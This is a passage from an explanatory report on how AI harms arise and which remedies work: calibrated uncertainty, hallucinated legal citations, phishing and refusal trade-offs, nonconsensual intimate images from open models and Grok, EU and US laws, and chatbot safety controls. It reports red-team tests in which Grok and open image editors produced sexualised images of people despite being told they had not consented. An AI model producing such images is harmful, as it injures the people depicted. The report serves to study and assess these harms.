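A developer can try to close the gap by training the model to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. The company that runs the product, or the user's employer, can instead make people check the model's answers. The value of either approach depends on how many checks it takes to find an error. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

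| What happens | Answers checked | Errors that remain | Checks per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user trusts everything | 0 | 10 | None found |
| The model expresses doubt about 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones | 20 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The model expresses doubt about 20 answers at random | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| The user checks everything | 100 | 0 | 10 |

When a model expresses doubt in the right places, people can find most of its errors with a fifth of the work. This could also help people who trust a model too little, by showing them which suggestions deserve more weight. One participant in the medical trial explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is a sensible reason only if the model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right.

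If a model's expressions of doubt don't track its errors, users who rely on them to decide which answers to check do no better than if they checked at random. A standard notice under every answer doesn't tell them which ones to check either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't significantly reduce its influence on them. Preference fine-tuning could also work against training a model to express doubt where it is likely to be wrong, if raters prefer answers that sound certain.

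Checking everything works in the example, but finding each error takes more work as models improve. If only 1 answer in 100 is wrong, the user has to check about 100 answers to find it. Many people will reasonably stop long before then and miss the error.

The mathematics tutor avoids this difficulty because students have to work out the answer anyway. Students who used it had exam results about 20% better than those who used the plain chatbot. Across these three cases, this is the only effect of a remedy that a randomised trial has shown. The approach suits a school, where students are meant to do the work themselves, but a lawyer who had to repeat all the research would save no time by using AI.

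Courts punish people who file AI output without checking it. By Vaquill AI's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026, even though the fine in *Mata* was widely known. Penalties may still have prevented some cases, because far more lawyers probably used AI by then. The median penalty in the American cases with a recorded amount was $3,000. Self-represented people face less risk of punishment. In Canada, where they make up most of the cases, 77% of the proceedings in the review that Droit-inc cites ended with a warning or no recorded sanction.

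Checking whether a case exists takes little time. At five minutes per decision, the lawyer in *Flycatcher* could have looked up all 60 in five hours, and software can do it faster. Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically, so he has an interest in this remedy. But a citation to a real case can also be wrong, and Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond invented material.

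In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years because of submissions she had drafted with AI. A cursory search of the court's own database would have revealed many of the errors, according to the press release quoted in UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants*. But Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that she had also cited real cases that contradicted her arguments. Someone has to read and understand the judgment to notice that, which is much harder for a person without a lawyer.

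## When users turn ordinary outputs against other people

Someone who receives a fraudulent email or finds her face on a fake nude image never asked a chatbot for anything, so she can't protect herself by checking its answers more carefully. Li and colleagues recorded malicious use more often than any other failure mode. It is also hard for developers to prevent, because the output may be exactly what an honest user would have wanted.

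### Whether safety is a property of the model

In the March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers can't prevent most misuse by changing the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, but a colleague could send the same words. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the model has no access to.

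A model could therefore refuse to write every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. Better training can't supply the missing facts. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might be able to fix jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, but a fraudster who asks for a persuasive email doesn't need one.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. Even if a model never wrote a falsehood, someone could have it summarise news stories accurately and then present them misleadingly. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. The same problem arises in a milder form with homework, because the model can't tell whether a question comes from a student's assignment.

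Their biology example is now less convincing. They argue that dangerous information is already online and that an attacker would mostly ask ordinary questions about bioengineering, so a safe model would have to refuse the whole subject. O'Brien and colleagues have since shown that filtering can remove specialised knowledge with no apparent loss outside biology. This gives developers an option between helping everyone and refusing all of bioengineering, although researchers with good reasons to ask also lose the specialised knowledge.

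Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, but they don't call training useless. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they think developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They say the same of copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also exclude overreliance on wrong medical or legal advice from their claim, and agree that it makes sense to study the model in those cases.

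Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the product or its setting. Choosing the best level takes skill, and blanket statements for or against either one don't help. This position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the two titles suggest, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how many exceptions there are.

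Supporters of acting on the model argue that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can prevent them most efficiently during development. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes this argument, although it calls many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling. Child abuse images are the clearest example, but even here the context can matter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows for police who need such material for an investigation and for testers who check a system's safeguards. A company can identify these few people, so its model can refuse everyone else without hindering honest users, whereas a model that refused to write emails would be useless to millions. Since almost no output is harmful in every context, it is more useful to distinguish outputs by how much harm a wrong refusal would do.

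*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. Unlike the maker of a self-driving car, who can list the roads it will use, the developer of a general chatbot can't list the people who will receive the emails it writes.

### Fraud and the cost of refusing emails

Training a model to refuse fraudsters can block far more honest requests than fraudulent ones when fraud is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 requests for a persuasive email come from fraudsters, and that the developer trains the model to refuse 90 of them and only 1% of the honest requests. The model then refuses 999 honest requests, or about 11 for every fraudulent one it refuses.

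Some of those 90 fraudsters will write the email themselves or go to another model. If 60 do, the refusals prevent only 30 fraudulent emails, and the model wrongly refuses 33 users for each email prevented. A safety test can measure the 90 refusals, but researchers would have to follow what people do after a refusal to find the 60. They would then have to find out how many of the 30 emails would have fooled anyone.

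Narayanan and Kapoor found in their own small tests that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a person from public information. They give no success rates and no comparison with emails written by people, so the tests show that such use is possible but not how much fraud it adds. They argue against relying on refusals because of what the model can't know, but they don't measure what refusals have changed. An experiment that sends model-written emails to volunteers could show how many people the emails fool, but not what else fraudsters could use, so it wouldn't settle either question.

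The argument fits requests that look wholly innocent, but it fits less well when the user reveals a harmful purpose, for instance by asking for help to cheat pensioners. A model can refuse that request without refusing to write marketing emails. The benefit may be small, because careful fraudsters will hide their purpose, but refusals could still protect some people from careless ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence where the fraud reaches its target. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can check the link or attachment that the model never received, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They can't stop a phone call in which a fraudster imitates an executive's voice, but a company could protect itself by requiring staff to confirm large payments through a second channel.

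A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also look for fraud after the fact. An account that has sent hundreds of requests is easier to judge than a single request, and an actual scam campaign can provide evidence of intent. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to know how well this worked.

The Knight Institute's essay warns against relying on a single defence. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but the broken levee, poor public services and other crumbling infrastructure had all contributed to the deaths. Raising a model's refusal rate likewise strengthens only one of the defences against harm.

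### Why refusing sexual images is cheaper

Narayanan and Kapoor at first listed intimate images made without consent among their exceptions, but they corrected the essay after a reader objected. As with the email, the model has no information about whether the person in the picture agreed, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images.

But they consider this refusal justified despite its drawbacks, and many developers already refuse these requests. People who want a nude image for art or private use lose something, but far less than people who can't get help with emails. Instead of refusing every request, a service meant for adult images could ask for proof that the person shown has consented.

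So fraud largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor, and intimate images support Cullen, as long as the model stays on its developer's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that, compared with what people could already do, open models add little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities but substantial risk of intimate images made without consent.

### Open models and their customised versions

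The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse, but can't stop people from retraining it. Many people do this with an adapter, a small file that changes the images a larger model produces. An adapter may add an artist's style or the likeness of a particular person.

In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on CivitAI, a site where people share image models. By January 2025, it offered 221,304 adapters. About 15% of them, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people. Some of these may not be tools for abuse, since someone might also want a politician's likeness for satire.

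They also found that the share of images rated above the site's all-audiences level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Most of that rise may not involve real people, and classifiers wrongly label pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. The figure is therefore a better guide to what the site's users like than to the number of victims.

People usually make adapters from small collections of their own, which they mostly don't disclose. Wagner and Cetinic therefore expect better curation of the original dataset to have limited effect. Creţu and colleagues similarly found that filtering child images gives no protection once a model's parameters are public.

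The companies that host these models still have some control. The non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image editors on Hugging Face, the dominant host of open models. According to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), seven of them undressed the person in a test photo when testers asked once, without trying to get around safeguards. One request per model is a small test, but the two editors that didn't comply offer little protection, because a person who wants such an image can use one of the other seven.

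Han (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, identified some high-risk image models that openly advertised sexual content and others that seemed harmless from their descriptions but proved unsafe in systematic testing.

AI Forensics also put up an app that recorded requests without making any images. Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026) reports that the app received more than 1,000 requests in a week. Almost three quarters were sexual, and 83% of those, or roughly 600, asked the app to undress the person in an uploaded photo. Women were the target in 95% of cases, and nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved photos of children. People who try an unfamiliar image app aren't typical of all AI users, so these shares apply only to that app, but they do show that the demand doesn't depend on hidden websites.

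Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual images made without consent, but only 3% of the apps that AI Forensics checked had safeguards of their own. Defenders of open models say a host isn't responsible for what people do with the models. But enforcement looks feasible, since AI Forensics built a prototype in August that automatically tests apps on the site and flags those that can produce such images.

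When one host bans harmful models, users can also move them to another. CivitAI banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban may still have made the models harder for casual users to find.

### What the restrictions on Grok changed

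Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late December 2025 it gained an image-editing feature, and users soon flooded X with sexualised images of women and girls, which they could both make and publish there. Grok runs on xAI's own servers, so the company could have restricted every way of accessing it.

The first response was to restrict access. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that by 9 January Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. The separate Grok app still let people create images for free.

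On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users. xAI also said it would block some image generation in places where it is illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026).

Nine Reuters reporters then uploaded photos of themselves to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions, warning that the person in the photo hadn't consented or would find the picture humiliating. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reports that the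 chatbot was still producing such images.

Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account on X, by contrast, no longer produced the same flood of images. The restriction seems to have limited publication on X while leaving private creation largely possible. That helps people whose pictures a large audience would otherwise have seen, but anyone could still make an image in the chatbot and post it elsewhere.

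The 82% doesn't show how much the restrictions changed the chatbot's behaviour, because Reuters has no matching figure from before 14 January. The first tests also began on the day of the announcement, when some changes may not have taken effect. According to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026), AI Forensics also found in mid-January that Grok could still make sexualised images of people. An overwhelming majority of the user-made content AI Forensics analysed showed nudity or sexual activity, but that share doesn't show how many of the people pictured were real or had consented.

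The Reuters test complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model can't refuse on grounds of consent because it doesn't know whether the person agreed. The reporters told Grok that the person hadn't consented, and it still complied with most requests. Missing context therefore doesn't explain these failures. Better refusal training or a filter applied to every route into Grok might have prevented them. The test can't show which would have worked better, since the reporters saw only the combined result of training and any filters. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked about the findings.

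Refusal training doesn't help a model detect when a user lies about consent. A company that wants to prevent edits made without consent has to refuse all edits that require it or check consent independently.

### What marks, removal duties and bans can do

Remedies outside the model act at different points between the making of an image and the harm to the person in it.

| Remedy | Prevents creation? | Limits spread? | Helps after the harm? |
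| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks on AI-made content, and software that detects them | No | Only if a platform acts on the mark | Can help show that an image is fake |
| US Take It Down Act | Not directly | Yes, after a valid request; penalties may also deter posting | Yes, by getting images removed |
| Bans on undressing tools | Partly, if authorities enforce them | Indirectly, through fewer images | Little, beyond complaints and fines |
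| EU prohibition from 2 December 2026 | Partly, including through safeguards in general-purpose products | Indirectly | People can complain or go to court |

#### Provenance marks

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

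A mark can help when the harm comes from deception, such as a fake photo of an explosion. It does less against phishing, because an honest company's AI-written newsletter would carry the same mark as the fraudster's email. Even a perfect label on a fake nude image doesn't stop people who know it is fake from sharing it to humiliate the woman it depicts. In *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also called labels and later removal far from sufficient.

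A missing mark does not prove that an image is real either, because people who run an open model on their own computers can often turn off the software that adds it. Narayanan and Kapoor see a wider drawback to such defences, which is that everyone has to learn new ways of judging whether a picture is genuine.

#### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that carry users' posts to provide a way to request removal. After a valid request, they have 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies they know of, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this duty. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088 (Orrick, *Nonconsensual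 Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

This can stop an image from spreading further, and a victim doesn't have to prove how someone made it. But a platform can meet the new 48-hour deadline and still let an image draw millions of views. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift circulated on X for hours and drew about 50 million views before X removed them, according to EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?*.

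The victim also has to learn that the image exists. At many South Korean schools and universities, people have exchanged fake explicit images in closed chat groups, where the person shown may never see them. The criminal penalties could deter some people from posting, but counting removals wouldn't measure how many.

European platform law has a similar limit. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal content once they know of it, and the largest must also assess and reduce risks. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, note that the Act covers such deepfakes only when people share them on online platforms. It can't stop someone from making an image and sending it privately.

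#### Bans on the tools

Britain announced in December 2025 that it would ban creating and distributing AI tools that undress people in photos. Making such images without consent was already a crime there, according to Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*. The new ban would target those who supply the tools rather than those who make the images.

The EU's prohibition goes further because it also covers general products with poor safeguards. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 bars companies from offering a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bars them from offering a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those who use a system, whom the law calls deployers, may not use even a lawful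 one to make such material.

The regulation doesn't settle the dispute over models. The safeguards it lists include data cleaning and refusal training as well as filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from producing the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it does. A company can't meet that standard just by pointing to a policy. But the standard applies to what a system produces, and no one has to show that fewer people became victims.

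The law makes some allowance for open models. Developers have to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that don't require significant technical changes, and their duty to correct problems after release depends on how they distributed the model. This probably leaves gaps for adapters that other people create later, although anyone who offers a system built for the banned purpose would still break the law.

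The definition of an intimate image also leaves out some of what caused the outrage over Grok. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Grok was used to make a fake image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. An ordinary bikini picture apparently falls outside the ban, even if it is humiliating. The digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objects that limiting protection to identifiable people makes it harder for victims to qualify, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

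Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities share enforcement, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed theirs, and appointments in 11 other countries were temporary.

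The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still online that day. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that none of the ten refused the artificial test photo and five delivered a nude image for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick. This falls far short of the reliable proof of consent that the regulation expects of services designed for intimate images.

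These results show slow compliance, but one day is too short to judge the ban. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects it to make such images harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The ban will be harder to enforce against sites hosted outside the EU, but authorities could put pressure on the companies that provide services to them. All ten sites in the Agora test used the internet company Cloudflare, eight let people log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. CivitAI's change of policy suggests that such pressure can work, at least on a business that needs to take payments.

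The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, before the ban applied. Researchers can compare visits in later months with that figure. A fall would be good evidence that the ban had made these sites harder to use, but some visitors might have moved to new sites or to models on their own computers. To find out whether fewer people were harmed, researchers would also have to survey potential victims, including those whose images never reached a public website.

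## Controls in the deployed product and the duties behind them

Laws on fake nude images apply to what people make with a model and where they post it. The company that runs a chatbot can also act during a conversation, and some American states now require it to. The table lists the main controls in roughly the order they apply in a conversation.

| Control | What it detects | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
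| Age estimation and parental controls | Signs that the user is a child | Restricts the chat and lets a parent change settings |
| System prompt | Nothing by itself | Gives the model the same instructions in every conversation |
| Classifier | Risky messages or conversations | Blocks a reply or triggers another control |
| Routing | A sensitive conversation | Has a different model write the reply |
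| Crisis referral | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Shows a hotline or another source of help |
| Reminders | Usually time spent | Suggest a break or state that the chatbot isn't human |
| Limits on use | Age or time spent | End the conversation or prevent it |
| Review after the fact | Patterns in stored conversations | Lets staff close an account, alert someone or change the product |

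*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes the safeguards that large companies have introduced voluntarily since 2024. It says there is too little information on how these safeguards work or how effective they are.

### Recognising a child

OpenAI uses a model to predict from people's behaviour whether they are under 18, and restricts the chat for those it identifies as minors. Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot only through a parent's account. Meta lets parents block AI characters and see which topics their teenagers discuss. These descriptions come from the companies and don't establish that fewer children come to harm.

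Age estimation software mistakes some children for adults and some adults for children. Suppose one user in ten is a child, and the software recognises 90% of children but mistakes 5% of adults for children. Among 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 children and 45 adults and miss 10 children. Those adults could prove their age with an identity document, but then the company would hold more personal data.

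Recognising that a user is a child helps only if the restricted chat is safer. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for younger users, an "unacceptable risk". Its testers sent more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and 25% of the time the chatbot offered no hotline or other help. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) quotes these figures from a complaint by the state of Oregon. Without results for the same prompts on the adult version, we can't tell whether the teenage version is safer.

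Parental controls also depend on parents, who have to manage different settings in every product their children use. Some people JCOTS consulted said that certain features don't work well for parents.

### One instruction for everyone

A system prompt doesn't have to detect people in trouble, so it can't miss them as a classifier can. It is also supported by some of the best evidence for any control in the table. Anthropic's tests with simulated users showed large improvements in how the model handled self-harm. In the Turkish mathematics trial, a tutoring prompt removed the harm that the plain chatbot did to exam results. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, instructing GPT-4o to affirm or criticise people changed how willing they were to repair a conflict.

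System prompts can help or harm people. But one set of instructions has to suit everyone who uses the product, which is harder for a general chatbot than for a school's AI tutor.

### Moderation systems on real incidents

A classifier can respond to an individual conversation if it detects the problem. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such systems would have caught past chatbot failures. The researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems.

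They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations with at least a large part of the text public. They made a corrected version of each by having GPT-4o redraft the chatbot's replies and a person edit them. They then tested ten moderation systems, plus three general language models instructed to act as moderators, on all 136 conversations.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
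| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |

The percentages in the last column come from the raw counts, because the paper's "false positive rate" doesn't appear to be the usual one, which is the share of harmless conversations that a system flags. For LLM Guard, that share is 51%. The paper gives 40%, which is the share of the system's 87 alarms that were wrong.

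The general models did much better than most of the specialised systems, but they had two advantages. They could read the whole conversation, while most of the others judged single messages or the latest exchange. They also received the list of hazards the researchers drew up from the same incidents.

More than a third of the incidents involved false information, which a moderation system can't detect without a reliable source to check against. If a chatbot tells the woman on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine, the sentence looks like any other polite answer. Generic filters also don't cover a company's own rules, such as which discounts its chatbot may offer.

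The 12% for OpenAI Moderation doesn't mean it would protect only 12% of harmed users. Le Jeune and colleagues selected incidents that could damage the company running the chatbot, and in almost 90% of them the main damage was to the company's reputation. Some of the replies were embarrassing rather than dangerous. The systems date from early 2025 or before, and 68 conversations are too few for a precise ranking. The test also covers only whether a system raises an alarm, not what would have happened to the user next.

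### Why most alarms can be false

Half of the conversations in RealHarm were harmful, but harmful conversations are rare in real use. With the same error rates, a much smaller share of alarms would therefore be correct in a deployed product.

In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, about 1 in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 90% of these cases, but it would also wrongly flag 5% of the other conversations. At that rate, 300,000 conversations would include about 1,000 real cases. The classifier would find 900 of them and raise 14,950 false alarms, so only about 6% of its 15,850 alarms would be correct.

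The same arithmetic applies to the better results in RealHarm, where 92% of the conversations GPT-4o flagged were harmful. With the same error rates and 1 harmful conversation in 300, only about 4% of flagged conversations would be harmful. That estimate is probably too low, because RealHarm's safe examples are corrected versions of disturbing conversations, which should be harder to recognize as safe than ordinary chats.

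An alarm that is right 6% of the time can still be useful. With about 17 false alarms for each correct one, a response is worthwhile if it helps a person in trouble more than 17 times as much as it harms a person who isn't.

| Response to each alarm | Cost when the alarm is false | Sensible at 6%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show a hotline number | Brief annoyance, and people may learn to ignore it | Probably |
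| Switch to a more cautious model | A slower or less useful answer | Yes, if the other model really is better |
| Have staff read the conversation | A stranger reads private messages; at five minutes per alarm, 15,850 alarms take about 1,320 hours | Only after a further check |
| Tell a parent or the police | Exposure of private thoughts, family conflict or a frightening visit | No |

A company can raise the share of correct alarms above 6% by adding a second classifier that checks the first one's alarms. If the second classifier is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 810 of the 900 real cases and only about 748 of the false alarms. Then 52% of the remaining alarms are correct, but the system misses another 90 people.

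It is hard to make two classifiers fail independently. If they were trained on similar examples, both might mistake a crime novelist for a murderer. In the worst case, the second classifier repeats all of the first one's mistakes and adds no protection. Safety engineers use the term "common mode failure" for systems failing in the same way at the same time, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the idea to judge the strength of AI guardrails.

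### Routing and crisis referral

Once a classifier has flagged a conversation, the product can send it to another model. OpenAI does this with some sensitive conversations, but it has published only the combined results of routing, retraining and other changes. Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, runs minors' accounts on a separate, more conservative model. So far, the claim that routing reduces harm comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI could test it by routing a random half of the flagged conversations and later asking users in both groups whether they had sought help.

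Independent tests of crisis referral measure whether a chatbot offers help, not whether anyone uses it. In a 2025 study cited by JCOTS, researchers simulated teenagers' health emergencies, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault, on 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. They pointed to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, while companion chatbots did so in 11.1%. Many companion chatbots therefore lack even an inexpensive control that other chatbots already have.

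Some parents want the company to contact them as well. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a family's allegation that their son asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died. If this is accurate, the 6% figure is a poor argument against an alert, because a direct question from a 15-year-old is much stronger evidence than a general vulnerability score. But alerts could stop teenagers from confiding in a chatbot or expose them to violence from a parent, so a trial of alerts would have to count those harms too.

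### Reminders and limits on use

California requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take a break every three hours. Most people don't talk to a chatbot for that long. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT, participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, or just under three hours over the four weeks. A reminder could still reach the heaviest users, who had the worst outcomes in that trial. JCOTS proposes a reminder every two hours for all users, but it acknowledges that legislators would be acting with "untested policy solutions".

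Reminders that a chatbot isn't human correct the belief that a person is typing, but a user can accept them and still believe the chatbot is conscious. The 19 harmed users whose chat histories Moore and colleagues studied had all treated the chatbot as sentient.

Experiments on related messages have had discouraging results. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labels on AI-written advice did little to reduce its influence. In the four-week trial, the text version of ChatGPT gave the most reminders of the value of human contact, but its users were slightly more dependent on it than people who spent the same amount of time with other versions. The trial didn't vary the reminders separately, so this can't show that they backfired. A lonely person might plausibly take such a message as a rejection, but testing that would require a separate trial.

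A limit on use is harder to ignore. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in 2025. The closest evidence on the effects of such a ban is the trial in which adults gave up AI assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely. But that trial used software to block more than thirty assistants, whereas a teenager who can't use Character.AI can open ChatGPT. In a survey of American teenagers, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. A limit can also remove something useful, since nearly 40% of the teenage companion users in another survey said they had applied social skills from the chatbot in real life.

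### Review after the fact

A company can also look through stored conversations for patterns that don't show in any single message, such as a plan that develops over weeks. This can reduce harm only if someone acts on what the company finds. Of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, 69% led to no change in how the chatbot operated, 19% led to a fix and 12% led to a shutdown.

The hardest decision is whether to warn the authorities about a user who may be violent. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and the software finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. Among 100 million users, it would find 90 attackers and flag about 100,000 innocent people.

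OpenAI denies having a legal duty to give such warnings. It has argued that courts shouldn't hold it to the standard of psychotherapists, who must report a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

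The arithmetic supports OpenAI's argument against a duty to report every alarm, but it helps a company less when its staff have read a specific and credible plan, because they then have much more evidence than a score.

### Auditing each user's interactions

The controls described so far target harms that a company has defined in advance. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that this approach overlooks harms that arise from one person's history with a chatbot that adapts to them. Ordinary audits usually test a model that has no memory of the user, average the results over broad groups and treat harm as fixed. Cha gives the example of a user who at first likes recommendations for food from their own culture but later sees them as stereotyping, while another member of the same group might never mind them.

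Her August 2026 proposal would let users mark the moment when a reply felt harmful and, if they wished, explain why. The mark would directly influence later replies instead of only going into a report for the developer. Users could also adopt, edit or reject descriptions written by people with similar experiences, so they wouldn't have to explain everything themselves.

Some users would lose more privacy than others. Someone whose needs match the chatbot's default behaviour would have little to correct, but a person from a minority might have to disclose their ethnicity, income or health to get equally suitable answers. A system could also infer some of this from their complaints alone. If they refused personalisation, they would be left with defaults made for the majority. Cha therefore wants participation to be voluntary and says that nobody's safety should depend on taking part.

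This position paper does not test the method, which covers only harms that users notice. A man who believes his relatives are spying on him is unlikely to mark the reply that agreed with him, and Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave those conversations above-average ratings. The victim of a fraudulent email has no conversation to mark. The method therefore seems better suited to stereotyping or an unwelcome tone than to delusions or misuse.

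### What the law requires of companion chatbots

In 2025, New York passed the first American rules specifically for chatbots. They require operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California followed with SB 243, which requires a protocol to keep companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. It also prohibits sexually explicit material for users known to be minors, and requires operators to tell minors that the chatbot isn't human and remind them every three hours to take a break.

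In the first seven months of 2026, legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills, and governors signed 16. Many resemble California's law. They typically add annual safety reports and leave enforcement to the state's attorney general, who often has few staff to spare. Congress hasn't passed a chatbot law, although the House has approved a bill that includes crisis resources and break reminders for minors.

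JCOTS thinks it makes little sense to regulate companion chatbots separately, because people use general-purpose chatbots for companionship too. In a British government survey, only 5% of those who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. The exemptions in California's law may also mean that it doesn't cover mainstream chatbots, and several advocacy groups withdrew their support after the bill was changed at the industry's request. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" remain vague, and no technical agency is responsible for clarifying them.

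A duty towards users known to be minors could discourage a company from finding out who is a minor. Requiring age checks would reduce the incentive to avoid finding out, but it would mean collecting more data about everyone.

These laws mostly prescribe controls without requiring proof that they work. One federal proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but it would also block state laws on the same subjects. Annual reports could also help if they counted missed crises and false alarms. The number of referrals alone is hard to interpret, because it could rise if the product got better at finding people in trouble or if it showed the hotline to everyone.

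### The main lawsuits

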